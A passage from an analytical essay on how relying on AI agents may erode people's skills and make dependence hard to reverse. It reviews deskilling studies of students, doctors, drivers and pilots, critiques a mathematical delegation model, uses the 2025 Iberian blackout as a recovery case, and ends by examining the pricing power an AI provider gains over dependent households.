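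Some tasks will still require a person's effort however good machines become, because their value depends on who does them. An agent could write a better speech for a grandmother's funeral than her son can, but the mourners want to hear from him. The same is true of an apology, and of the bedtime story in Boyd's example. These tasks are worth doing without any artificial obstacle. But people could easily hand them over by mistake, because an agent can produce the words as readily as it orders milk, and a tired parent may not stop to ask whether the child wanted more than the words.

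## Do people lose the abilities they hand to machines?

A father who leaves the electricity bill to an AI agent may find, years later, that he can no longer handle it himself. This matters for his freedom even if he never misses the chore, because a family that can still run its own house can more easily leave its provider. Researchers have tested students, doctors, drivers and pilots who handed part of their work to a machine and then had to manage without it. Most of these studies found some weakness, though it is often hard to prove that the machine caused it.

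Handing over a task can leave people worse off in different ways. A daughter who grows up with the agent may never learn to read a tariff. Her father, who used to compare tariffs every spring, may get worse at it. Her mother may still be able to do it but have lost the confidence to try. Only the father's case is deskilling in the strict sense, since the daughter never had the ability and the mother still has it. The daughter needs lessons, the father needs practice, and the mother may only need to get through one bill by herself.

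### Students who asked for the answer

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiment, run at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. The school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, so the classes were much alike before any of them used AI. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

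The classes differed only in how students practiced. Some students had their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
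|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Adjusted for earlier grades, the exam scores of students who had used GPT Base were 17% lower than those of students who had used only books. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the book group.

Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base harmed students mainly because they used it as a "crutch". The message students sent most often was a request for the answer. The model's mistakes seem to have mattered less. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its errors on a practice problem did little to predict how badly its users did on the matching exam problem. If the "crutch" explanation is right, a more accurate model would not have protected students, and they might have asked it for even more answers.

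The students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The students took the exam straight after practising, so the experiment measured what they learned from a single lesson, not what they remembered a year later. It also showed a failure to learn, not the loss of an ability they already had, and other research suggests that AI doesn't always cause that failure. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who read mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against about 2% for those who got no help. An agent that explained its choice of tariff could leave the daughter knowing more about electricity than her parents did. But she would have to want the explanation, and she has no upcoming exam to motivate her, as the Turkish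 students did.

### Doctors who looked less carefully

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors did without it.

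The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Allowing for chance, the true fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues report this as a 6% drop, but six percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate.

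That is a large loss for such experienced people in so short a time, and AI may not have caused all of it. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But Poland had suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of patients, including those examined with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

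Oddly, the doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, which is less than they had found on their own a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But the figures would look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

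Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors in Norway perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted how often each doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres. The rate for the six experienced doctors barely changed, going from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the most examinations, the less experienced group's first and last rates were almost the same. AI had helped these doctors while they used it, but had neither taught them anything lasting nor made them worse.

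Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. Doctors who get used to a machine catching what they miss may stop looking so hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at finding breast cancers on X-rays when they merely expected AI support. If this happened in Poland, the doctors had lost some vigilance, which people can recover much faster than a skill.

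The Norwegian study could have missed a small loss of skill, especially among the beginners, who were gaining experience throughout. One of them did only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. But the study is a useful check on the Polish result, which many people cite as settled. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

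### Drivers and pilots

Satellite navigation is older than AI assistants, so its effects have had more time to appear. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 in Montreal. In one test, participants stood at the centre of a virtual maze, from which paths led out towards a landscape of mountains, trees and pyramids. They saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one led to a hidden object. They could remember where the object lay among the landmarks, or memorise a rule such as "when I see the pyramids, go left". The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that the rule could mislead participants but remembering the object's location still worked.

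Drivers who had used GPS for more hours over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. Bad navigators might simply rely on GPS more, so Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers about three years later. Spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more since the first test. Feeling that they had a poor sense of direction also wasn't why the heavier users had turned to GPS.

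This makes it more likely that GPS caused the decline, but people can be bad at finding their way without knowing it. The researchers had not planned the second test, and with only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers could have produced the pattern. Four years later, *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) still found little research on how using GPS relates to people's ability to navigate without it. The Montreal study is a reason to take Weiser's worry about spoken instructions seriously, but it doesn't prove him right.

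Airline pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The researchers recorded when a pilot strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) explains that they had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks, so paying attention to the machine may help to preserve the skill.

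Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand, so they could show which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost. Still, research from the 1970s had found the same pattern in pilots who took a break from flying. These pilots kept their hand-flying skills if they had learned them well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of where they were deteriorated within months.

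### The person kept for emergencies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why such losses matter most when something goes wrong. Her essay "Ironies of Automation" discussed people who run chemical plants, steelworks and similar processes. Engineers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever they can't work out how to automate. An operator then has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens. Taking over also requires more skill than running the process normally did, because the situation is unusual, yet the operator now gets hardly any practice.

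Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and relied on what they had learned then. Their successors would not have that knowledge. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Suppose the family's heat pump breaks down on a January night. The agent can't identify the fault and every engineer on its list is busy, so it asks the father what to do. He last dealt with a heating fault four years ago, and this one is probably harder than any he dealt with then, because the agent has been fixing the easy ones without him. If he is away, the agent has to ask his grown-up daughter, who has never dealt with a heating fault.

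Bainbridge's argument applies only if a person has to take over. If a second AI from another company could diagnose the heat pump, the father's lack of practice would hardly matter. But the second AI is no help if the same power cut or network failure stops both. Aviation regulators can tell pilots to fly by hand more often, and a government might ask other people who supervise machines to do similar practice, but nobody trains householders like the father to supervise the machines in their homes.

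### People who say they are dependent

Some researchers have asked people whether they feel dependent on AI, instead of testing what they can do without it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. Those 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups.

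Many of the 74 participants said their skills were fading. A programmer who had gone from writing code to reviewing the AI's code felt their ability to write it weakening. Another participant felt almost "helpless" without a chatbot when starting on something new, despite knowing "logically" that they could learn without one. That person had lost confidence, but perhaps not skill. Losing confidence and losing skill can reinforce each other, since someone who doubts her ability will ask the chatbot sooner and practise less.

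Surveys are a good way to study people's confidence, which they know better than anyone else, but a much worse way to study their ability. The students in Bastani's study had learned less without noticing, and the programmer may have noticed a rustiness that a week's practice would cure. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but the participants had rated themselves. Even if the ratings were accurate, the explanation may be that people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

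Feeling dependent on AI is also different from needing it for something one can't otherwise get. The 74 participants saw signs of dependence in frequent use, using AI to save effort, and handing over their thinking. Yet they mostly disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence, many of which borrow from research on addiction. Their typical answer to the statement that they could not bear to lose access was the strongest disagreement available.

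Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires miss what young people mean by dependence. They may be right, but the answers also suggest that many people who call themselves dependent could stop if they had to. The survey can't show how common the feeling is, because the participants came from an interns' newsletter and a website that pays people to answer surveys.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI may weaken critical thinking in some contexts, but that the research is new and needs confirmation. There are few long-term studies, outside researchers can rarely see how people actually use chatbots, and it is hard to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. They call the fear that such losses could add up across a whole society "highly speculative". The Norwegian study, published four months later, is the kind of evidence they wanted because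 it followed the same doctors after they no longer had the AI. Researchers have also fitted a mathematical model to some of these studies, but that can't replace long-term observation.

### From thinking tasks to gardens and boilers

Nearly all the research on AI concerns thinking tasks, such as solving equations, writing code or spotting a growth on a screen. It applies most directly to the desk work that the family's agent already does, such as choosing a tariff, planning a week's meals and noticing that a bill looks wrong. These are also thinking tasks, and people can fail to learn them or stop paying attention to them in much the same way.

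Growing food, mending a roof and keeping a stove alight also take manual skill. None of these studies tested such skills after years of help from robots, so the findings on pilots are the best guide. If gardeners are like pilots, a woman who pruned apple trees for twenty years will still make a clean cut after ten years without practice, but she may have forgotten which branches bear fruit and which month to prune in. A retired electrician could still wire a socket long after forgetting how to trace a fault. This is reassuring only about people who once learned the skill well. Their grandchildren would never have learned it if machines had always done the pruning and wiring.

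Some skills also take much longer to relearn than others. A cook who burns the onions knows within minutes and can try again the next evening, but a gardener who sows too early may have to wait a year. A family that had forgotten how to do both would therefore relearn cooking long before gardening.

A lack of land or equipment, rather than skill, often keeps people from providing their own food and heat. A father who remembers how to lay a fire can't heat a flat that has no chimney, and most city families lost their land and wells generations before AI existed. Practising old skills would protect these families less than it would protect a student or a doctor, and a camping stove and two weeks of tinned food might help them more.

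### When is losing a skill harmless?

Hardly anyone regrets being slower at mental arithmetic than their grandparents. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use this example to present an objection to worrying about deskilling. Calculators are very reliable, the skill they replace is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm, so people lose almost nothing by forgetting the skill.

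Ibrahim and colleagues reply that people cannot rely on language models, the systems behind chatbots, as safely as they rely on calculators, because the models are not yet consistently right. The models also take over reasoning, writing and judgement, which people need for many other things, including checking the models' answers.

The point about reliability gets weaker as models improve. GPT-4 failed on about half of the Turkish school's problems in 2023, and the best models now would get nearly all of them right. The point about judgement is stronger, but much of what the family's agent does, such as remembering when to put the bins out, involves so little judgement that handing it over doesn't make anyone reason worse.

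Losing a skill is harmless only if the tool that replaces it is both accurate and available when people need it. A calculator works without a network and belongs to the person who bought it, but an AI agent could choose the right tariff every time and still stop working during an outage or a payment dispute.

Even so, a family can be better off with a dependable machine and rusty skills. Suppose a clumsy agent fails ten times a year, and each failure takes the parents an hour to fix because they are well practised. A better agent fails once every two years, but the parents are so out of practice that fixing it takes eight hours. They lose ten hours a year with the first agent and four with the second. Bainbridge was right that each failure becomes harder to deal with, but the number of failures may fall faster than the difficulty rises. This calculation counts only lost time, so it is a poor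 guide when a failure can do worse harm, for instance if the heating fails while the grandmother is staying.

The narrowness of each skill is also less reassuring when one agent takes over hundreds of them. The parents could forget how to compare tariffs, find an engineer or budget for the month, and any one of these losses would be trivial. But if they forget all these skills, one by one, they lose the broad ability to run a house, which includes knowing how one task affects another.

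Children still learn at school what multiplication means, although they will do most of it by machine. As adults, they can then tell that they typed a wrong digit when a week's groceries come to $3,000. The parents could probably forget most of what the agent does for them without much harm if they kept a similar rough sense of what heating and food should cost, and knew whom to call when the house goes cold.

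## When does dependence become hard to reverse?

A family that has forgotten how to run its own house can ask somebody who still knows, but forgetting would be far more dangerous if nobody knew. E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagines such a world. People live underground, each in a private room, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, light, music and conversation at the press of a button. They need respirators to breathe on the surface. When the authorities abolish respirators, only a few lecturers complain, because hardly anyone still wants to go out.

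By then nobody can repair the whole system, because there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The people who once did left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. When Vashti, a lecturer, complains that her music has gone wrong, she learns that she can reach the Central Committee only through the committee she is complaining about. The fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater stinks, and people get used to both. When their beds stop appearing, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine, needs repair itself. Somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the central power station in France. Soon the light and air fail, and the people underground die.

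Long before that, they could not manage without the Machine, leave it or get it changed, though most of them worshipped it. Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops* reads the story as a choice between Vashti's passivity and the energy of her son Kuno, who briefly escapes to the surface. But Kuno still dies beside his mother when the underground city collapses. The survivors are the Homeless, who already lived on the surface.

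Forster's Machine cannot think, whereas an advanced AI might understand the whole system better than any engineer and repair itself. People who relied on it would still be in trouble if it failed in a way it couldn't fix, or if they wanted to stop using it and couldn't.

### How two equations produce a trap

Forster says little about how sensible people could get into this position. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer an explanation in the form of a mathematical model. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (people cannot do a task at all) to 1 (they are fully competent). Delegation, D, is the share of tasks they hand to the AI. The AI's own capability, K, is measured on the same scale as H and stays fixed. Capability changes at the speed

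dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster when they have some ability to build on (H + ε), and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The learning rate is α, and ε, normally 0.01, is a small allowance for training that lets even people with no ability start again. The second term is forgetting. People forget at a rate β, and they lose more ability when they have more of it and delegate more.

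Park and colleagues usually set α at 0.05 and β at 0.03. With these values, a society whose capability H is 0.8 gains about 0.005 per time step if it delegates a tenth of its tasks and loses about 0.021 if it delegates nine tenths.

Delegation changes too:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ measures how strongly they respond to the difference, K − H. They also copy one another, so delegation grows with the share already delegated, D, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. The factor D(1 − D) keeps D between 0 and 1.

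The equations have two stable states, to which people return after a small disturbance. In one, people are fully competent and delegate nothing, which is stable as long as K is below 1. In the other, they delegate everything and can do nothing themselves, which is stable for any K. Between these states, a better AI leads people to delegate more, so they practise less and get worse, which makes the AI look better still.

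Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation, and ran the simulation 50 times for each value of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The fall was steepest near K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. They estimate K by dividing an AI's scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by human experts' scores. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. By this measure, AI reached the threshold with GPT-4 in March 2023.

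In the simulations, people kept more of their capability when the AI sometimes failed, because they had to do the work themselves during each failure. With K at 0.9, capability settled at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Planned practice had a similar effect. In runs where the AI failed 5% of the time, capability was 0.159 without planned practice and 0.305 when people had to do 20% of tasks without AI.

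Park and colleagues say the practice preserved 92% more capability. That is correct, but it makes the result look better than it was, because the simulated people started with a capability of about 0.8 and still lost more than 60% of it. They passed 0.5, the level Park and colleagues call resilient, only when they did 40% of tasks without AI.

People might also use the time they save to improve at something else, as Gehlen hoped. Park and colleagues tested this in a version with two skills. When the AI was good at only one, people who put all their freed time into the other skill ended up slightly more capable overall. When the AI was good at both, people lost both skills.

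### Forgetting or delegating?

Park and colleagues' equations don't support their conclusion that a society which delegated to AI for ten years would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

If the AI disappears after people have lost all their ability (H = 0) and D stays at 0, they begin to learn very slowly, at the speed αε. Park and colleagues take 1/(αε) as the recovery time, which is 100/α when ε = 0.01. With α = 0.05, that gives the 2,000 time steps in their supplement. But people learn faster once they know something. Solving the first equation with the same ε shows that H rises from 0 to 0.5 in ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α, which is about 92 steps when α = 0.05. Elsewhere in the paper they give a recovery time of 77.8, which is much nearer to 92. In this model, then, people could regain half of an ability in less time than the roughly 154 steps they take to lose 99% of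 it when they delegate everything.

The trap comes mainly from the second equation, because people who have lost their skills keep delegating and so never practice. The social-pressure term makes the trap almost impossible to escape. Once everybody delegates everything and nobody can do anything, D stays at 1 even if K is 0. In the model, people keep delegating all their work because everyone else does, even when the machine can do none of it. Real people would not behave like this. If the agent stopped paying the family's bills, the parents would notice the reminders and start paying by hand, however badly.

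But if the AI still works, people may have good reasons to keep delegating. A father who could relearn heating repairs in a month but sees no point is in a different position from one who wants to learn and can't. Both have low H and high D, so they look the same in the model.

The threshold also depends on where people start. With γ and δ both at 0.5, as in the main simulations, delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H. The simulated people began with H near 0.8 and D near 0.1, so they delegated more once K exceeded 0.7. If they had begun at 0.95 and 0.02, the threshold would have been 0.93. Park and colleagues describe a diagram for that second starting point in which capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. The father, who ran the house for years before the agent arrived, might therefore keep his skills while living with an AI that would stop his daughter from acquiring them.

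The effect of a rule requiring 20% practice is just as sensitive to the parameter values. If people always delegate 80% of their tasks, H settles close to 1 − 4β/α, as long as that is well above zero. When people forget a tenth as fast as they learn (β/α = 0.1), H settles at about 0.61. When they forget a quarter as fast, it settles at about 0.10. At Park and colleagues' usual ratio of 0.6, H would end up below 0.01. Their simulation gives 0.305, apparently in part because it assumes that AI can take over only 70% of tasks, an assumption that appears in neither equation.

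### What the numbers rest on

The answer therefore depends on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn, which nobody has measured well. Park and colleagues estimated β from the studies of Turkish students, Polish doctors and Montreal drivers, and from research on airline pilots. In each case, they chose the β that fit one figure for the ability lost and one for the time it took. A single point can't show whether the curve has the right shape, and they acknowledge that such fits have "zero degrees of freedom". The fits also don't estimate α, which they set to 1 for this purpose.

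Some of the figures are also doubtful measures of loss. The Turkish students had failed to learn something new, which is different from forgetting. Park and colleagues treated a 38% failure rate on a test of situational awareness as a 38% fall in pilots' average ability. But suppose the pass mark is 70 and every pilot's score drops by five points. If 38% of the pilots used to score between 70 and 74 and the rest scored higher, 38% now fail, although the average has fallen by only five points.

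The largest set of data comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and took the share of people online in each country as a proxy for delegation. Their model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores with three adjustable numbers. Fitting a separate straight line to each country works slightly better but takes thirty. This counts in the model's favour, but going online is a poor measure of delegating mathematics, and nearly all the data are older than ChatGPT. Park and colleagues note that scores were falling before the pandemic, but on average they fell by 11 points in the fifteen years to 2018 and by 17 in the next four, when many schools closed.

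PISA is also their only source that gives both rates. The estimate of β/α from PISA is about 0.31, but given the uncertainty in α alone, it could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Depending on where the ratio falls in that range, people who practised 20% of the time could keep most of an ability or almost none of it.

No study has yet observed the sudden collapse or the failure to recover. Park and colleagues cite the Turkish students as early support, saying that those who delegated completely had lasting deficits. But those students took their exam straight after practising, so nobody knows how long the deficit lasted. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model. They are probably right that delegation and loss of skill can each increase the other, but the figure of 0.85 deserves little weight, and a government should not choose 20% practice over 10%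 or 40% because of these simulations.

### Trades, parts and food

Park and colleagues took the idea for their model from *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and relies on them for functions it once performed itself. It has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome over some 200 million years and can't get those genes back. People can keep abilities outside their heads, in manuals, colleges and workshops. The model represents this reserve as ε, and Park and colleagues recommend keeping it above about 0.10 with training programmes, records and apprenticeships. By the first equation, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 would halve the time people need to get from nothing to half their former ability.

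Manuals alone may not be enough. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the engineers left full directions, but their successors still couldn't repair the Machine. People learn a trade largely from others who practise it, so rebuilding takes longer when few of them are left. Suppose a country needs 10,000 heating engineers and has 1,000, and each engineer can train two apprentices every four years. The number of engineers would triple every four years and reach 10,000 after about eight and a half years. If only 100 were left, it would take nearly seventeen years. If there were none, the first apprentices would have to teach themselves from manuals and by working on broken heat pumps.

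A trade can disappear without anybody deciding to give it up. Each family that lets a robot fix its heating makes a reasonable choice. But when too few students enrol, the local college closes its course, and when too few heating engineers buy valves, the wholesaler stops stocking them. Then a family that would still rather hire a person can't find one. This kind of social pressure is more believable than the one in the equations, because neighbours' choices can limit a family's options even if the family doesn't copy them.

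A country could keep every manual and train thousands of engineers, and still be unable to recover from an AI failure because it lacked a part that costs a few dollars. A retired engineer who understands a heat pump perfectly may be unable to make its circuit board. If the factory that makes the boards runs on the same AI, and its machines contain boards from another factory which that AI runs, people could restart production only with spares made before the failure. They would also have to know which factory to start first.

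Food is the hardest case because people cannot go long without it. Suppose AI-run farms, warehouses and lorries feed fifty million people in a country where farmers could feed only thirty million without AI. The government has the legal power to switch the system off, and its engineers know how. But twenty million people would then go hungry unless the country could import enough food, so the government will keep the system on.

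The harm from switching the system off depends on how long it stays off and how suddenly it stops. With three weeks of food in store, the country could stop the system for two weeks to correct a fault. If it needed ten years to build a replacement, no store would last long enough, but it could replace the system one region at a time while the other regions' systems kept running. A government may never choose to abandon the whole system at once, even if it has planned to be able to.

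The world already depends on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser in a similar way. By common estimates, it helps grow food for nearly half of humanity, so no government could safely ban it overnight. But as with a regulated water supply, this dependence hardly takes away people's freedom, because many companies make fertiliser, farmers can choose among them, and governments limit how much farmers spread near rivers.

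*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. This can happen gradually, without a single disaster to alert them, while they remain alive and prosperous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also distinguishes catastrophes humanity can recover from and those it can't. It counts "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, among the risks that don't require any AI system to behave badly.

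These distinctions are useful, but they don't explain how to tell when a society's dependence has become hard to reverse. A country that has never tried to manage without a system can easily overestimate or underestimate how well it would cope. Real failures provide some evidence because they force people to manage without the system.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. ENTSO-E's expert panel found no single cause. Voltage rose quickly in Spain, and generators disconnected to prevent damage. This raised the voltage further, so more generators disconnected.

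Grid operators were too slow to stop the Iberian blackout. Spanish operators lower excess voltage partly with devices called shunt reactors, which they switched on by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and that the operators had no time to connect the rest. An automatic defence that cuts off some customers also started, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the panel wants automation to replace manual steps such as switching on the reactors.

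Having people keep doing a fifth of the work by hand can be risky. Grid operators who switched equipment manually to stay in practice would make some blackouts more likely. They can practise more safely in a simulator or on a power station that nobody needs that day.

Restarting a dead grid presents the same problem as Forster's Mending Apparatus, because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators need a few that can start without it, which is called a black start. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators did this after the blackout. In northern Portugal they used Tapada do Outeiro, a gas plant that doesn't sell electricity on the market and is kept only as a reserve. In the south they used a hydroelectric plant, Castelo de Bode, and a link to Spain. Spain's nuclear plants could not help with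 the restart and needed emergency generators for cooling.

Spain also drew power from its neighbours. An hour after the collapse, France reconnected a line to Catalonia, supplying 700 megawatts within minutes and later up to 2,000. Morocco sent 900. By 15:30, eight separate areas of Spain were running on black starts, in which power plants restart without electricity from the grid, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, although some first attempts had failed. Spain was meeting about half of its demand by 23:00 and 99.95% by 07:00 the next morning.

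Meanwhile people had to buy food and get home, but card terminals, cash machines and payment apps had failed across much of the peninsula. For many people, cash became the only way to pay (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025, *Keep calm and carry cash*). Card spending in shops fell by about 41–42% in the affected areas. Cash helped only people who already had some or could find a working machine, and only because shops still accepted it. If most shops had gone cashless, a family with €200 at home could have bought very little.

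Having a backup doesn't ensure that people can use it. Some Spanish ambulance services had old VHF radios that could work without the mobile network, but they rarely used them, and staff often didn't know how. No ambulance service had a plan for a blackout. At least one person died when a ventilator at home lost power.

Spain recovered without most people knowing anything about electricity, because a few engineers understood how to do a black start and had the right power stations. Park and colleagues' H is an average over everyone, so it would hardly change if those engineers forgot how to do this, although the country might then be unable to restart its grid. For infrastructure, keeping a small number of people and machines ready matters more than giving everybody a little practice. But somebody has to test that they are ready, and the final report recommends mandatory black-start tests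 every three years, or after significant equipment changes, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

The blackout is weak evidence about a longer failure. It lasted less than a day for nearly everyone, the equipment was mostly intact, and the engineers had been running the grid that morning. People could eat the food they had at home. After three weeks without power, shops would have been empty, and few pumps could have delivered the fuel that emergency generators needed. Engineers who had left the grid to an AI for twenty years would also have been less able to restart it.

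Operators can store a copy of an AI system, and unlike a retired engineer, the copy loses no skills over time. It could run again as soon as it had computers and electricity. This would protect people well against a faulty update or a damaged data centre, less well against a flaw that the copy shares, and not at all if its owner refused to run it.

Spain could also rely on France because the French grid had separated from the Spanish one within seconds and kept running. Two countries that rely on the same AI may lack this protection, even if they have separate power lines, farms and governments, because one faulty update could stop the AI in both countries at once.

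## What power does the provider gain?

Even when the technology works, the company that owns a family's AI agent can take it away because it wants more money, suspects the family of wrongdoing or has lost interest in the product. Engineers can't fix this the way they can end a blackout by restarting the grid.

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In March 2026 he told an investors' summit in Washington that he expected OpenAI to sell intelligence by the meter, as "a utility, like electricity or water", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. He hoped to make it "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the energy industry, though he admitted the idea had not quite worked there. He worried that if companies build too few data centres, they will have to charge more or turn customers away, and only the rich will have access (The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells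 BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026)).

Gizmodo's writer imagined someone who couldn't pay their intelligence bill. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* reports a broader worry about what happens once schools, workplaces and governments depend on systems that private corporations own. Altman's hope of abundance answers only the first criticism, because more data centres would make the family's agent cheaper but would still let its provider close their account.

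### The most a provider can charge

A provider can raise its price until the family would do better to leave. The family can move to a rival or manage without an agent, and will choose whichever costs less, so the provider can charge no more than the lower of those two costs.

Suppose the agent costs $30 a month and a rival charges the same. In the first month, switching to the rival would take the parents 12 hours. At $20 an hour that is $240, or $10 a month if they expect to stay with the rival for two years, so switching would cost them $40 a month in all. Doing the paperwork themselves would cost more, at six hours or $120 a month, so the provider can charge up to $40 a month before the parents would be better off leaving.

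After four years, both costs have gone up. The agent has built up records that the rival can't read, and dozens of shops and engineers would have to approve a new one, so moving now takes 60 hours, the equivalent of $50 a month over two years. The parents are also out of practice, so the paperwork would take them 12 hours a month, and they would lose another $60 to late fees and bad tariffs.

| Situation | Monthly cost of using a rival | Monthly cost of doing without | Most the provider can charge |
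|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $40 | $120 | $40 |
| After four years | $80 | $300 | $80 |
| After four years, no rival left | – | $300 | $300 |
| No rival left, but parents kept in practice | – | $120 | $120 |

While a rival exists, the parents' lost skills don't affect the price, because they would never choose to do without the service. Once the rival has gone, those lost skills cost them up to $180 a month. Keeping in practice insures the family against that expense, though it looks wasteful until they need the skills.

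At $300 a month, the parents would still have no reason to cancel, but they would be worse off than if they had never signed up, because the same chores used to take only $120 worth of their time. Mohseni (2026) describes the general pattern in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargain failed, and the relationship can make that fallback worse. Both sides can then willingly accept a deal that leaves the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

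Competition for new customers might protect the family. Providers who expect to earn more from settled customers will compete to sign up new ones with free trials and low opening prices. Economists call this pattern "bargains then rip-offs", and over ten years the early savings may offset much of the later overcharging. Google's free Tasks mode could be one such bargain. But these offers help only customers who sign up while several companies are competing for them.

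The other protection is a single price for everybody, since customers who could easily leave then hold the price down for those who can't, provided there are enough of them. Suppose some families would pay up to $80 and others up to $300. Ignoring the cost of running the agent, the provider earns more by charging $300 and losing the first group once the second group exceeds about 27% of its customers. The provider may also be able to charge families different prices, because it can see each family's bank balance and knows better than they do how long moving would take.

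### Refusing, changing and watching

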